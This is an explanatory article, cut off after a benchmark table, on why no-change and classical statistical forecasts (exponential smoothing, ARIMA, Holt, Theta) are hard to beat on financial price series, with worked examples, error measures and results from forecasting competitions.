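# Why naive and classical statistical forecasts are hard to beat on noisy financial price series

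## What it means to forecast a price and to beat a simple forecast

Forecasting a financial price means estimating, from information available today, the value of a share, a stock index or a currency at a later date. The simplest method, called the no-change or naive forecast, repeats the latest observed price. Classical statistical methods, such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA models, extrapolate one series from its own past, while neural networks can draw on many series at once. On many asset prices, none of these methods is reliably more accurate than the no-change forecast. *Mind the naive forecast!* (2025) compared eight statistical and machine-learning methods and found none that consistently beat it on exchange rates and stock prices. Many of the same methods clearly beat it on macroeconomic price indices, so the difficulty lies in the series as well as in the methods.

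In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) trained neural networks on about 3,840 daily closes of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, together with interest rates, unemployment, consumer sentiment and other indicators. They then forecast each of the next 966 closes one day ahead. No model in the study beat the no-change forecast, which predicts that each close will equal the previous one. The typical error of the no-change forecast was 53.16 index points, while their best single-layer LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences) averaged 54.06 over 30 training runs. The LSTM's predictions track the index closely on a plot and have a correlation of 0.9972 with it, but the no-change forecast has a correlation of 0.9973.

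The correlation is high because the index rose from about 4,500 to more than 6,000 points during the test, so any forecast that stays within about 50 points of the previous close will correlate almost perfectly with the outcome. The plot is misleading because a line of no-change forecasts is just the price line moved one day to the right. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that the eye picks up the small horizontal distance between the two lines, whereas the forecast error is the vertical distance, which can be much larger.

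In *Stock price forecasting with Deep Learning*, Moudiki drew such plots for seven indices and shares using only no-change forecasts. The plots look excellent, yet the forecast line moved in the same direction as the price on only 44 to 49 percent of days. A trained model can also end up making nearly no-change forecasts without its developers intending it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Stock Transactions* (2025), a price model came within 2 percent of the next close 75.52 percent of the time, but it was more or less repeating the current price. Repeating the current price exactly would have scored 76.56 percent.

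### Prices, returns and random walks

Write Pₜ for the price at the end of day t. The return is the proportional change since the day before:

rₜ = Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁ − 1

The log return is ln Pₜ − ln Pₜ₋₁. For small price changes, it nearly equals the simple return. A rise from 100 to 102, for example, is a simple return of 0.02 and a log return of 0.0198. Researchers often prefer log returns because those of successive days add up to the log return over the whole period.

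If today's price is Pₜ, a forecast r̂ of tomorrow's return implies a price forecast of Pₜ(1 + r̂). Forecasting a zero return is therefore the same as forecasting no change in the price, and predicting prices is the same task as predicting returns. The two look different when plotted because today's price, which is already known, makes up nearly all of tomorrow's. A plot of returns leaves that part out, so the no-change forecast appears as a flat line at zero.

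The no-change forecast is the best possible one if the price follows a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous value plus an unpredictable step:

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + εₜ₊₁

Here ε has an average of zero whatever has happened before. In a random walk with drift the steps have a non-zero average d, so that Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + d + εₜ₊₁. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, gives the forecast that belongs to each. Without drift, the forecast for k periods ahead is the latest price. With drift, it is the latest price plus k times the estimated drift, and the usual estimate is the average past change:

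d̂ = (Pₙ − P₁) / (n − 1)

Only the first and last prices enter this formula, so the estimate depends heavily on where the history begins. In finance the model usually applies to log prices. The estimated drift is then the average past return, which gives the historical-mean forecast.

The no-change and historical-mean forecasts are close together at short horizons. In Nau's figures for the S&P 500 from 1950 to July 2009, the average monthly rise was 0.57 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.2 percent. Ignoring a true drift of that size would raise the mean squared error by less than 2 percent. For the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro from 1999 to 2009, Nau could not distinguish the drift from zero, because the average daily change was about 0.6 of its standard error. A stock index's drift adds up over several years, so the historical mean is the harder benchmark to beat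 at those horizons.

### Testing on later data

A model with enough parameters can fit past prices closely by matching their random movements, so a close fit is little evidence that the model will forecast well. Researchers therefore test models out of sample, where each forecast can use only data available before the date being forecast.

In the usual form, the forecast start date moves forward one day at a time. The researcher fits the model to, say, the first 1,000 days and forecasts day 1,001, then adds the actual price for day 1,001 to the data and forecasts day 1,002, and so on to the end of the series. Hewamalage and colleagues distinguish an expanding window, which keeps all past data, from a rolling window, which drops the oldest day whenever a new one is added. Some researchers refit the model at every step. Others, especially those using neural networks, update the model's input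 with new prices but retrain it only occasionally. The benchmark must be updated on the same schedule. The historical mean forecast for day 1,001 is the average of returns up to day 1,000, and the no-change forecast uses the newest price each day.

By contrast, a no-change forecast made on a single date for the next 50 days is a horizontal line. It looks much worse on a plot, but for a random walk it is still the best forecast anyone could have made on that date.

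### Measuring the error

Suppose the history of a price series is 96, 99, 97, 99, 100. The average change is 1, so a random walk with drift forecasts the latest price plus 1. For simplicity, the drift stays at 1 during the test. The next four prices are 102, 101, 104 and 103.

| Actual price | No-change forecast | Error | Forecast with drift | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 100 | 2 | 101 | 1 |
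| 101 | 102 | −1 | 103 | −2 |
| 104 | 101 | 3 | 102 | 2 |
| 103 | 104 | −1 | 105 | −2 |

**Mean squared error** is the average of the squared differences between outcomes y and forecasts ŷ:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)²

The mean squared error is (4 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 3.75 for the no-change forecast and (1 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.25 for the forecast with drift. Many studies report its square root (RMSE), which is in the same units as the price. The 53.16 index points above are an RMSE.

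**Mean absolute error** ignores the signs and does not square:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ|

Both forecasts score 7/4 = 1.75 on this measure. Their squared-error scores differ because squaring gives extra weight to the one error of 3. Some studies express each absolute error as a percentage of the actual price and then take the average (MAPE), which is small for almost any sensible forecast of a daily price. *High-performance stock index trading* (2019) cites an earlier model of the S&P 500 with a MAPE of 1.08 percent. The no-change forecast had a MAPE of 0.83 percent over the same period.

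**Out-of-sample R²** compares a model with a stated benchmark:

R² = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(benchmark)

With no change as the benchmark, the forecast with drift has an R² of 1 − 3.25/3.75 = 0.13. With the drift forecast as the benchmark, the no-change forecast has an R² of −0.15. A negative R² means that the model did worse than the benchmark. Readers need to know the benchmark to interpret any R², and in studies of stock returns it is often the historical mean.

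**MASE**, the mean absolute scaled error, comes from *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. It makes errors comparable between series with different price levels:

MASE = MAE / average absolute one-step change in the history

The changes in the history were 3, −2, 2 and 1, with an average size of 2, so both forecasts have a MASE of 1.75/2 = 0.875. Even the no-change forecast scores below 1 here, because prices moved less in the test than in the history.

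An R² of 0.13 would be remarkable if it lasted, but in this example it depends on a single day. Without the third forecast, the no-change forecast would have had the lower squared error. A Diebold-Mariano test checks whether the average difference between two forecasts' errors, measured in the same way on the same dates, is larger than chance would explain if the forecasts were equally accurate. It divides that average by its standard error, allowing for any correlation between nearby dates.

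In the invented example the ratio is about a quarter, which is not evidence of a difference in accuracy. Sitaula and Opitz applied the test to an average of ten LSTMs and an average of ten simpler recurrent networks. Both had slightly larger errors than the no-change forecast. The p-values were 0.178 for the LSTMs and 0.250 for the simpler networks. These results do not establish that the networks were as good as the no-change forecast because, as the two researchers point out, 966 days were too few to settle so small a difference.

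### Why a good forecast looks flat

The choice of error measure determines what the best forecast is. Let Y be tomorrow's price or return, and take all averages given what is known today. For any forecast x,

E[(Y − x)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − x)²

The expected squared error of a forecast x is Var(Y) + (E[Y] − x)², where the mean and variance are conditional on what is known when the forecast is made. The forecaster can't change Var(Y), and the second term is zero when x equals E[Y], so the conditional mean minimises the expected squared error. For absolute error, the best forecast is the conditional median. If x is below the median, Y is more likely to be above x than below it, so raising x slightly reduces the expected error until x reaches the median.

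The difference can be large for a lopsided quantity. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset value that is usually small and occasionally very large. One forecaster knew the true conditional mean every day, while another always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the informed forecaster had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). The choice of error measure matters less for daily share returns. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, note that the median daily return is close to zero, so a zero forecast is a strong benchmark on either measure.

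Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin also split the variance of returns into the variance of the conditional mean, which a perfect forecaster would capture, and a remainder that nobody could forecast from the same information. The first part's share of the total is the highest R² that any model can reach. Studies of daily share returns typically report an out-of-sample R² below 1 percent. If the true ceiling were 1 percent, the standard deviation of the ideal forecasts would be a tenth of that of the returns, and the forecasts would look almost like a straight line when plotted beside the returns.

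People often mistake a flat forecast, one with the same value for every future date, for a fault. Hyndsight's *Flat forecasts* (2012), a blog post by the developer of a forecasting package, responds to users who reported such forecasts as a bug about once a week. The forecast is usually a mean, and the mean may well be the same for every date. The post also mentions a consultant who added random noise to his forecasts so that clients would stop asking about the flatness, which made the forecasts less accurate.

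A forecaster can make a flat forecast and still expect the price to move. Nau forecasts 1.418 dollars per euro for each of the next 20 business days, with a 95 percent range that widens to between 1.350 and 1.486 by the last day.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When a model fails to beat the no-change forecast, people draw three quite different conclusions from it.

Calling prices **unpredictable** means, strictly, that the expected next return is the same whatever today's information is. If so, a model using that information can beat the no-change forecast only by luck or by including a constant drift. The usual evidence cannot establish such a strong claim. Nau found no significant correlation between successive changes in the euro's exchange rate and called the series an almost perfect random walk. But with 2,669 observations, a correlation of 0.03 would probably not have been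 significant. It would correspond to an R² of about 0.1 percent, so the changes could still be slightly predictable.

**Prices are predictable, but too weakly to improve the measured error.** In Sitaula and Opitz's test on the S&P 500, a model with an R² of 1 percent against a no-change forecast would have reduced the RMSE from 53.16 to about 52.9 points. Retraining the same LSTM from a different random start typically shifted its error by twice as much, so a real signal can easily go undetected in such a comparison. Campbell and Thompson's *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* showed that even a variable with a real and unchanging ability to predict stock returns is quite likely to forecast poorly out of sample for long periods.

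A price change can be predictable but too small to trade on profitably. Suppose a model correctly identifies days on which a share will rise by 0.05 percent on average, but buying and selling the share costs 0.1 percent. The model's forecasts are more accurate than a forecast of no change, but anyone who trades on them loses money on average.

*Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) found that many predictive regressions beat the historical mean once the signs of the coefficients and forecasts were restricted. The improvement in R² was small but large enough to matter to an investor who weighs average return against risk. The no-change forecast, by contrast, is accurate but gives a trader no reason to buy or sell. *High-performance stock index trading* points out that models with similar errors can differ greatly in profit, so only a test of a specific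 trading strategy, with its costs included, can show whether a forecast makes money.

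## How the simple methods work and why they nearly agree on prices

Every classical method estimates the current level of a series, and some also estimate a trend, the amount the level rises or falls each period. The forecast is the level plus whatever the trend adds by the target date. For most asset prices, the best estimate of the level is close to the latest price, and the trend is tiny compared with ordinary daily movements. The methods therefore produce similar forecasts, even though their formulas look different.

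Each method can take either prices or log prices as input. Below, P̂ₜ₊ₕ is the forecast made at time t for h periods later.

### No change and drift

The no-change forecast is P̂ₜ₊ₕ = Pₜ, which has no parameters. The drift forecast is P̂ₜ₊ₕ = Pₜ + h d̂, where the one parameter, d̂, is the average past change.

If the steps of a random walk are independent with standard deviation σ, the variance of their sum over h periods is hσ², so the typical error grows with the square root of h. In Nau's euro example, a standard error of 0.00775 dollars for one day becomes 0.035 dollars for 20 days. The drift term grows faster, in proportion to h.

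### Simple exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level, Lₜ, and moves it part of the way towards each new price:

Lₜ = αPₜ + (1 − α)Lₜ₋₁

P̂ₜ₊ₕ = Lₜ for every h

The parameters are the weight α, between 0 and 1, and a starting level. Software usually picks the values that minimise the squared one-step forecast errors over the price history. Substituting the formula into itself shows that the level is a weighted average of all past prices, with weights α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on. With α = 0.8, the latest price gets 80 percent of the weight and the one before it 16 percent.

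*Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, rearranges the update as Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + αeₜ, where eₜ = Pₜ − Lₜ₋₁ is the latest forecast error. When α = 0, the level never changes. When α = 1, the level always equals the latest price, so smoothing gives the no-change forecast.

### ARIMA models, and when smoothing is optimal

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. In an ARIMA(p, d, q) model, d is the number of times the forecaster takes differences of the series, p is the number of past differences in the equation and q is the number of past shocks. With d = 1 and ΔPₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁, the model is

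ΔPₜ = c + φ₁ΔPₜ₋₁ + … + φₚΔPₜ₋ₚ + εₜ + θ₁εₜ₋₁ + … + θ_q εₜ₋q

The forecaster estimates c, the φs and the θs, usually by maximum likelihood. To forecast several steps ahead, the forecaster sets future shocks to zero and feeds each forecast into the next. ARIMA(0,1,0) is the random walk, with drift if c is not zero.

Now take ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant:

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + εₜ₊₁ + θεₜ

The next shock εₜ₊₁ is unpredictable, so the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is Pₜ + θεₜ. The current shock εₜ is just the error of the previous forecast, Pₜ − P̂ₜ. Hence

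P̂ₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + θ(Pₜ − P̂ₜ) = (1 + θ)Pₜ − θP̂ₜ

This is the smoothing update with α = 1 + θ. Later shocks also average zero, so the forecast is the same at every horizon. If a series follows an ARIMA(0,1,1) process with θ between −1 and 0, simple exponential smoothing with this α has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast based on the series' past.

The result goes back to a 1960 paper by the economist John Muth, as cited in *Martingale unobserved component models* (Shephard, 2013). The result doesn't make smoothing a good method for every series. Ledolter and Box proved that a widely used group of smoothing procedures is optimal only for a limited subclass of ARIMA processes (*Conditions for the optimality of exponential smoothing forecast procedures*, 1978).

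An ARIMA(0,1,1) process arises naturally when someone observes a random walk with noise. Suppose that an underlying value μ follows a random walk, and that each recorded price differs from it by a temporary amount u:

Pₜ = μₜ + uₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ

The noise might come from trades that happen to occur at a dealer's buying price one day and selling price the next. Pollock works out how the noise affects price changes in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*. The change in the recorded price is ηₜ₋₁ + uₜ − uₜ₋₁. Today's noise raises today's change and lowers tomorrow's by the same amount, so successive changes are negatively correlated. Changes two or more periods apart share no noise term and are uncorrelated. An ARIMA(0,1,1) model produces the same pattern of correlations.

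Let q be the variance of the walk's steps η divided by the variance of the noise u. Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, equates the correlation between successive changes in the two descriptions:

−1/(q + 2) = θ/(1 + θ²)

This rearranges to θ² + (q + 2)θ + 1 = 0. The solution between −1 and 0, with 1 added, gives the best smoothing weight:

α = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

This is the weight after a long history. Early on, the best weight is higher if the forecaster knows little about the starting level.

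The ARIMA form also shows how much smoothing improves on the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast has a mean squared error of σ²(1 + θ²), where σ² is the variance of the shocks, and the smoothing forecast has a mean squared error of σ². The R² of smoothing relative to the no-change forecast is therefore θ²/(1 + θ²).

| q | Correlation of successive changes | Best α | R² against no change |
|---|---|---|---|
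| 1 | −0.33 | 0.62 | 12.7% |
| 10 | −0.083 | 0.92 | 0.7% |
| 100 | −0.0098 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

At q = 100, the forecast puts 99 percent of its weight on the latest price. The correlation between successive daily price changes is then −0.0098, and it would take about 40,000 changes, or 160 years of trading, for a correlation that small to reach the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Koopman calls q the signal-to-noise ratio. A high q means that nearly all of each price change is permanent, so smoothing has hardly any temporary noise to remove, but it does not mean that returns are easy to predict.

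### Holt's method and the damped trend

Holt's method adds a trend b, which it revises after every forecast error. With eₜ = Pₜ − Lₜ₋₁ − bₜ₋₁,

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + βeₜ

P̂ₜ₊ₕ = Lₜ + h bₜ

The parameters are α, β and starting values for the level and trend. A price above its forecast raises the level and the trend, and the forecast then extends the new trend indefinitely.

The damped version shrinks the trend by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, in every period. The error is now eₜ = Pₜ − Lₜ₋₁ − φbₜ₋₁, and the equations become

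Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

bₜ = φbₜ₋₁ + βeₜ

P̂ₜ₊ₕ = Lₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₜ

The trend can add at most φbₜ/(1 − φ) to the forecast at any horizon, which is four times the current trend when φ = 0.8. Gardner and McKenzie developed this damped version in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985) because forecasts with an undamped trend tended to overshoot at long horizons. They argued that the fitted φ should be close to 1 when a series has a strong trend and lower when the trend is erratic.

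Most of the other methods are special cases of the damped trend. The table combines cases listed in *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) with the equivalences in OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS*.

| Method | α | β | φ | Equivalent ARIMA model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0,1,0) |
| Drift | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0,1,0) with constant |
| Simple smoothing | between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | (0,1,1) |
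| Smoothing with drift | between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | (0,1,1) with constant |
| Holt | up to 1 | above 0 | 1 | (0,2,2) |
| Damped trend | up to 1 | above 0 | between 0 and 1 | (1,1,2) |

With α = β = 1 and φ below 1, the damped trend becomes ARIMA(1,1,0). Its forecast for tomorrow is today's price plus a fraction φ of today's change. On a series close to a random walk, the values of α, β and φ that forecast well are close to those in the first or second row, whichever method the forecaster starts from.

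### The Theta method

Theta looks unlike the other methods, because it splits the series into two lines and forecasts them separately. Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016), in *Models for optimising the theta method and their relationship to state space*, set out the standard version. The forecaster first fits a straight line A + Bt to the history by least squares, and then forms a second series that doubles each price's distance from the line:

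Zₜ = 2Pₜ − (A + Bt)

The average of the line and Z is the original series. To forecast, the method extends the straight line, applies simple exponential smoothing to Z and averages the two results. The parameters are A, B, α and a starting level.

The original description of the Theta method took several pages of algebra. In *Unmasking the Theta method*, Hyndman and Billah (2001) showed that its forecasts are the same as those of simple exponential smoothing with drift, where the drift is half the slope of the straight line fitted to the series.

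Smoothing produces a weighted average, so smoothing Z gives the same result as smoothing 2Pₜ and the line separately and subtracting. Smoothing the prices gives the usual level Lₙ. Smoothing a line that rises by B per period gives a value that lags behind it, and over a long history the lag settles at B(1 − α)/α. Half the smoothed Z is therefore

Lₙ − ½[A + Bn − B(1 − α)/α]

Adding half of the extended line, ½[A + B(n + h)], cancels A and Bn:

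P̂ₙ₊ₕ = Lₙ + ½B[h + (1 − α)/α]

Each further period adds B/2 to the forecast. The term (1 − α)/α makes up for the lag of the smoothed level. It is zero when α = 1, so the forecast is then the latest price plus h times half the slope. In a short series there is also a small start-up correction, which *The Theta Model*, in the documentation for the Python statistics package statsmodels, includes in its formula.

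The number 2 is the method's "theta" (θ). Other values change only how much of the slope B the forecast keeps, since the drift is (1 − 1/θ)B. With θ = 1 the method is simple smoothing, and with very large values it keeps nearly the whole slope.

The standard procedure's test for seasonality can give wrong results on prices. Before fitting, the procedure compares the autocorrelation at the seasonal lag with a threshold. Fiorucci and colleagues caution that this test is unreliable when autocorrelations decline slowly, as happens in a random walk. For 1,000 prices and a five-day week, the threshold is about 0.16, while the autocorrelation of the price level at five days is usually close to 1. The test will then detect a weekly pattern in a series that has none, so it is safer to switch the test off for prices.

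### Five prices, all the methods

This example uses the prices 100, 102, 101, 103 and 104. The smoothing methods start from a level of 100, and Holt's method and the damped trend method also start from a trend of 1.

With α = 0.8, simple smoothing moves the level from 100 to 101.60, 101.12, 102.62 and 103.72. Holt's method with β = 0.2 forecasts 101 for the second price. The actual price is 102, so the error is 1, the level becomes 101.80 and the trend rises to 1.2. After the fifth price, the level is 103.96 and the trend is back at 1.00.

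For Theta, the fitted line is 99.3 + 0.9t, and Z is 99.8, 102.9, 100, 103.1 and 104.2. Smoothing Z with α = 0.8, starting from its first value, gives 103.87, and the line reaches 104.7 one period ahead. Their average is 104.29. Running simple smoothing on the original prices with a drift of 0.45 gives the same number.

| Method | One step ahead | Five steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 104.00 | 104.00 |
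| Drift, d̂ = 1 | 105.00 | 109.00 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.99 | 103.99 | 103.99 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.8 | 103.72 | 103.72 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 101.61 | 101.61 |
| Holt, α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 104.96 | 108.96 |
| Damped trend, same with φ = 0.8 | 104.40 | 105.67 |
| Theta, α = 0.8 | 104.29 | 106.09 |
| ARIMA(0,1,1), θ = −0.2 | 103.72 | 103.72 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), φ = 0.1 | 104.10 | 104.11 |

The damped forecast would level off at 106.56, however far ahead it went.

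The five-step forecasts differ by more than seven points, but the example exaggerates the disagreement. Its average change is 1 and the standard deviation of its changes is 1.4, a ratio of 0.7. The ratio for daily S&P 500 returns is about 0.03, calculated from Nau's monthly figures. A smoothing weight of 0.2 would also be a strange choice for a share price, because it treats most of each day's change as temporary.

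### How software chooses a model

Automatic ARIMA software usually chooses between models with an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Akaike's criterion, leaving out a constant, is

AIC = n ln(σ̂²) + 2k

Here n is the number of price changes, σ̂² is the average squared one-step error on the historical data, and k is the number of parameters. The preferred model is the one with the lowest value.

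Suppose the software is choosing between ARIMA(0,1,0) and ARIMA(1,1,0), and successive changes have a sample correlation of r. The extra parameter multiplies σ̂² by about 1 − r², which lowers the first term by about nr², but it also adds 2 to the penalty. The software therefore keeps the parameter only if |r| is larger than about √(2/n), which is 0.045 for n = 1,000 changes.

If the price really is a random walk, r will pass that threshold by chance in about 16 percent of samples. The Bayesian information criterion, which has a penalty of ln n per parameter (about 6.9 here), would lead to the wrong choice in less than 1 percent. Software that compares many candidates makes mistakes more often than this, but the mistakes tend to be small, because a coefficient of 0.05 changes tomorrow's forecast by only 0.05 percent after a rise of 1 percent.

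A constant (drift) term has to pass the same test, so its t-statistic must exceed about 1.4 in absolute value. The drift in Nau's euro series has a t-statistic of 0.6, so the criterion would drop it. The drift in nearly 60 years of monthly S&P 500 data has a t-statistic of about 3.6, so the criterion would keep it. With the same average growth but only one year of daily data, the expected t-statistic is about 0.5.

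According to OTexts, information criteria cannot be used to choose between ARIMA and exponential smoothing models, because software computes their likelihoods in different ways. They also cannot be used to compare ARIMA models with different orders of differencing (d). Software therefore has to choose d first, usually with a statistical test, before it compares the remaining models. If it wrongly chooses d = 2, every remaining candidate extends the recent trend.

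Fitting without any penalty almost never selects the plain no-change forecast. Gardner and McKenzie (2011) fitted the damped trend to 3,003 series from the M3 forecasting competition by minimising squared errors on the history. With one set of starting values, the fit reduced to a random walk in none of the series, and with another, in only 0.1 percent of the monthly series, though they had expected this to happen fairly often. About 99 percent of the series received some drift or trend. A flexible method can always fit the past at least as well as its special cases, so this result is weak evidence of which forecast is best.

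The starting values also changed which special case the fit selected. It selected the full damped trend in 43 percent of the series with one set of starting values and 28 percent with the other. The average error, on a symmetric percentage scale, was nearly the same, at 13.5 and 13.8 percent. Most of the series were not asset prices, but the results show that methods with different names can produce nearly the same forecasts.

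### What an unnecessary trend costs

If a price is a random walk without drift, the no-change forecast has a mean squared error of hσ² at horizon h. A trend estimate b̂ depends only on past steps, which carry no information about future ones. Adding h b̂ to the forecast therefore raises the mean squared error to

hσ² + h² Var(b̂)

The proportional increase is h Var(b̂)/σ², so an error in the trend matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

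For an average of n past changes, Var(b̂) is σ²/n, and the increase is h/n. On a long random walk, Theta's regression slope has a variance of about 1.2σ²/n. Theta halves the slope, which divides the variance by four, so its increase is 0.3h/n when α = 1. In Holt's method with α = 1, the trend is an exponentially weighted average of past changes, with a variance of σ²β/(2 − β). A longer history does not reduce this variance.

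The next table gives the increase in mean squared error over the no-change forecast, for 250 past changes, α = 1, β = 0.2 and φ = 0.8.

| Method | 1 day | 5 days | 20 days | 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.4% | 2% | 8% | 100% |
| Theta | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 30% |
| Holt | 11% | 56% | 222% | 2,778% |
| Damped trend | 4% | 10% | 5% | 0.4% |

A β of 0.2 is high for a price, and software fitting a long history would usually estimate a much smaller value. But even with β = 0.01, Holt's method would add 10 percent to the mean squared error at 20 days and 126 percent at 250 days. Damping removes the problem at long horizons because the trend's total contribution stops growing while the random walk's variance keeps rising.

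Data from outside finance show a milder version of the same pattern. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie compared Holt's method with and without damping on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series. The average absolute error one period ahead was 8.7 percent without damping and 8.3 percent with it. At 18 periods ahead, it was 24.8 percent without damping and 21.7 percent with it. An earlier study ran Holt's method on the same series with different starting values that often produced negative initial forecasts, and its average error at 18 periods was 48.3 percent.

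### How far the forecasts can move from the latest price

A simple smoothing forecast differs from the latest price by (1 − α) times the latest forecast error. With α = 0.99, if the price is 1 percent above its forecast, the next forecast is only 0.01 percent below the price. The difference can be noticeable only if much of each price change is temporary, in which case successive changes would be clearly negatively correlated. ARIMA models with a few extra terms also stay close to the latest price. At an R² of 1 percent, their forecasts typically differ from it by a tenth of a normal day's movement.

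Drift and Theta forecasts can move further from the last price, but slowly. At Nau's long-run average growth rate, an S&P 500 index at 5,500 points would rise by about 1.5 points a day, compared with a typical error of 53 points in Sitaula and Opitz's test. The drift forecast would include all of that daily rise, and Theta about half.

Drift matters more over longer horizons. On Nau's monthly figures for the S&P 500, the accumulated drift equals one standard deviation of the accumulated noise after about 54 months. At that horizon, the no-change forecast has twice the mean squared error of a forecast that uses the true drift. Estimating the drift from 713 past months would add only about 8 percent to the drift forecast's mean squared error, as long as the average growth rate stayed the same. For the euro, even if the small average change in Nau's sample were a real drift, it would take about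 30 years to equal one standard deviation of the noise.

Of these methods, only Holt's method without damping is likely to produce forecasts that move far from the latest price within days or weeks. It does so when β is well above zero, which improves accuracy only if recent price trends tend to continue.

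## On which series the classical methods win

The simple methods give nearly the same forecasts for a share price, so the choice between them matters little. Their forecasts can differ a great deal on other series, and researchers have compared them on many thousands of series since the 1970s. Classical methods have done best on yearly, quarterly and monthly economic data, while neural networks now clearly lead on energy use, road traffic and weather. Neither group reliably beats the average of past returns at forecasting asset returns.

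### The Makridakis competitions

In 1979 the forecasting researchers Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared ARIMA models, then the most popular statistical approach, with much simpler methods. One of these was Naïve 2, which removes any seasonal pattern, makes a no-change forecast and then puts the seasonal pattern back. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) recounts their findings, which academic statisticians did not welcome. Naïve 2 was on average 1.4 percent more accurate than ARIMA, and simple exponential smoothing was 2.61 percent more accurate.

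Makridakis later organised a series of forecasting competitions. M1, published in 1982, used 1,001 series, and M2 followed in 1993 with only 29. Both led to similar conclusions. M3 (2000) had 3,003 series and 24 methods, and Theta won. Its average error was 13.01 percent on a symmetric scale, which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. This was 2.46 percentage points lower than the error for Naïve 2, 1.31 points lower than for simple smoothing and 1 point lower than for ARIMA.

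Few of the M3 series resembled a daily price. The International Institute of Forecasters lists 731 macroeconomic and 308 financial series, and all but 29 of the financial ones were yearly, quarterly or monthly.

The M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, used 100,000 series, of which about a quarter were financial and a fifth macroeconomic. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network. Its error was 9.4 percent lower than the organisers' benchmark, an average of three exponential smoothing forecasts. According to Uber's *M4 Forecasting Competition*, pure machine-learning methods were less accurate than ARIMA or exponential smoothing. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly classical methods.

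Makridakis and Petropoulos present M4 as the end of a long "forecasting winter" in which complex methods had failed to improve accuracy. They put the winner's improvement over Naïve 2 at 19.3 percent. The M3 differences are in percentage points, so they can't be compared directly with that figure. Theta's error in M3 was 2.46 points lower than Naïve 2's, a reduction of 16 percent, so a simple method had already achieved a similar improvement in 2000, though on different series.

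The overall M4 scores mostly reflect low-frequency data. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) lists the number of series at each frequency. The last column of the table comes from *Benchmark Results* (2025), part of the documentation for temporalcv, a software package for testing forecasts. The package's developers reran automatic versions of the classical methods on up to 1,000 M4 series per frequency.

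| Frequency | Series in M4 | Share | Periods to forecast | Winner in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 23% | 6 | Theta |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 24% | 8 | Exponential smoothing |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 48% | 18 | Exponential smoothing |
| Weekly | 359 | 0.4% | 13 | Exponential smoothing |
| Daily | 4,227 | 4.2% | 14 | No change |
| Hourly | 414 | 0.4% | 48 | ARIMA |

In the rerun, the no-change forecast won only on the daily series. The rerun is a minor source and lists the winners without their margins, but an M4 team had a similar experience. In *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in M4 competition*, Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020) forecast the daily series with an ensemble of five statistical methods and a tool that searched for similar movements in other series. Most of their improvement over a no-change forecast came from the search for similar movements.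 It worked partly because the test periods of different series fell on different dates, so one series could contain information about what happened later in another. A forecaster in real time would not have had that information.

Castle and colleagues also explain why Theta does well on the rest of the data. Its halved trend is a compromise between ignoring growth and assuming it will continue in full, and one of their general principles is that forecasters should dampen trends. They caution against reading too much into a single ranking, because when they made one-step forecasts of the yearly M3 and M4 series from successive dates, the order of the methods could change.

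The competitions turned to live asset prices only with M6.

### Classical methods on current general benchmarks

Most pretrained forecasting models appeared after M4, and their developers usually test them on large collections of series from many fields. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) covers 144,000 series and reports results by field. The scores below use the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a whole forecast distribution lies from the outcome. Each is divided by the score of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement. The last column compares ARIMA with the best of the 18 models in the main results.

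| Field | ARIMA | Theta | Best model | Extra error of ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Sales | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 33% |
| Energy | 0.86 | 2.29 | 0.63 | 38% |
| Transport | 0.79 | 1.48 | 0.48 | 65% |
| Web and cloud services | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 78% |
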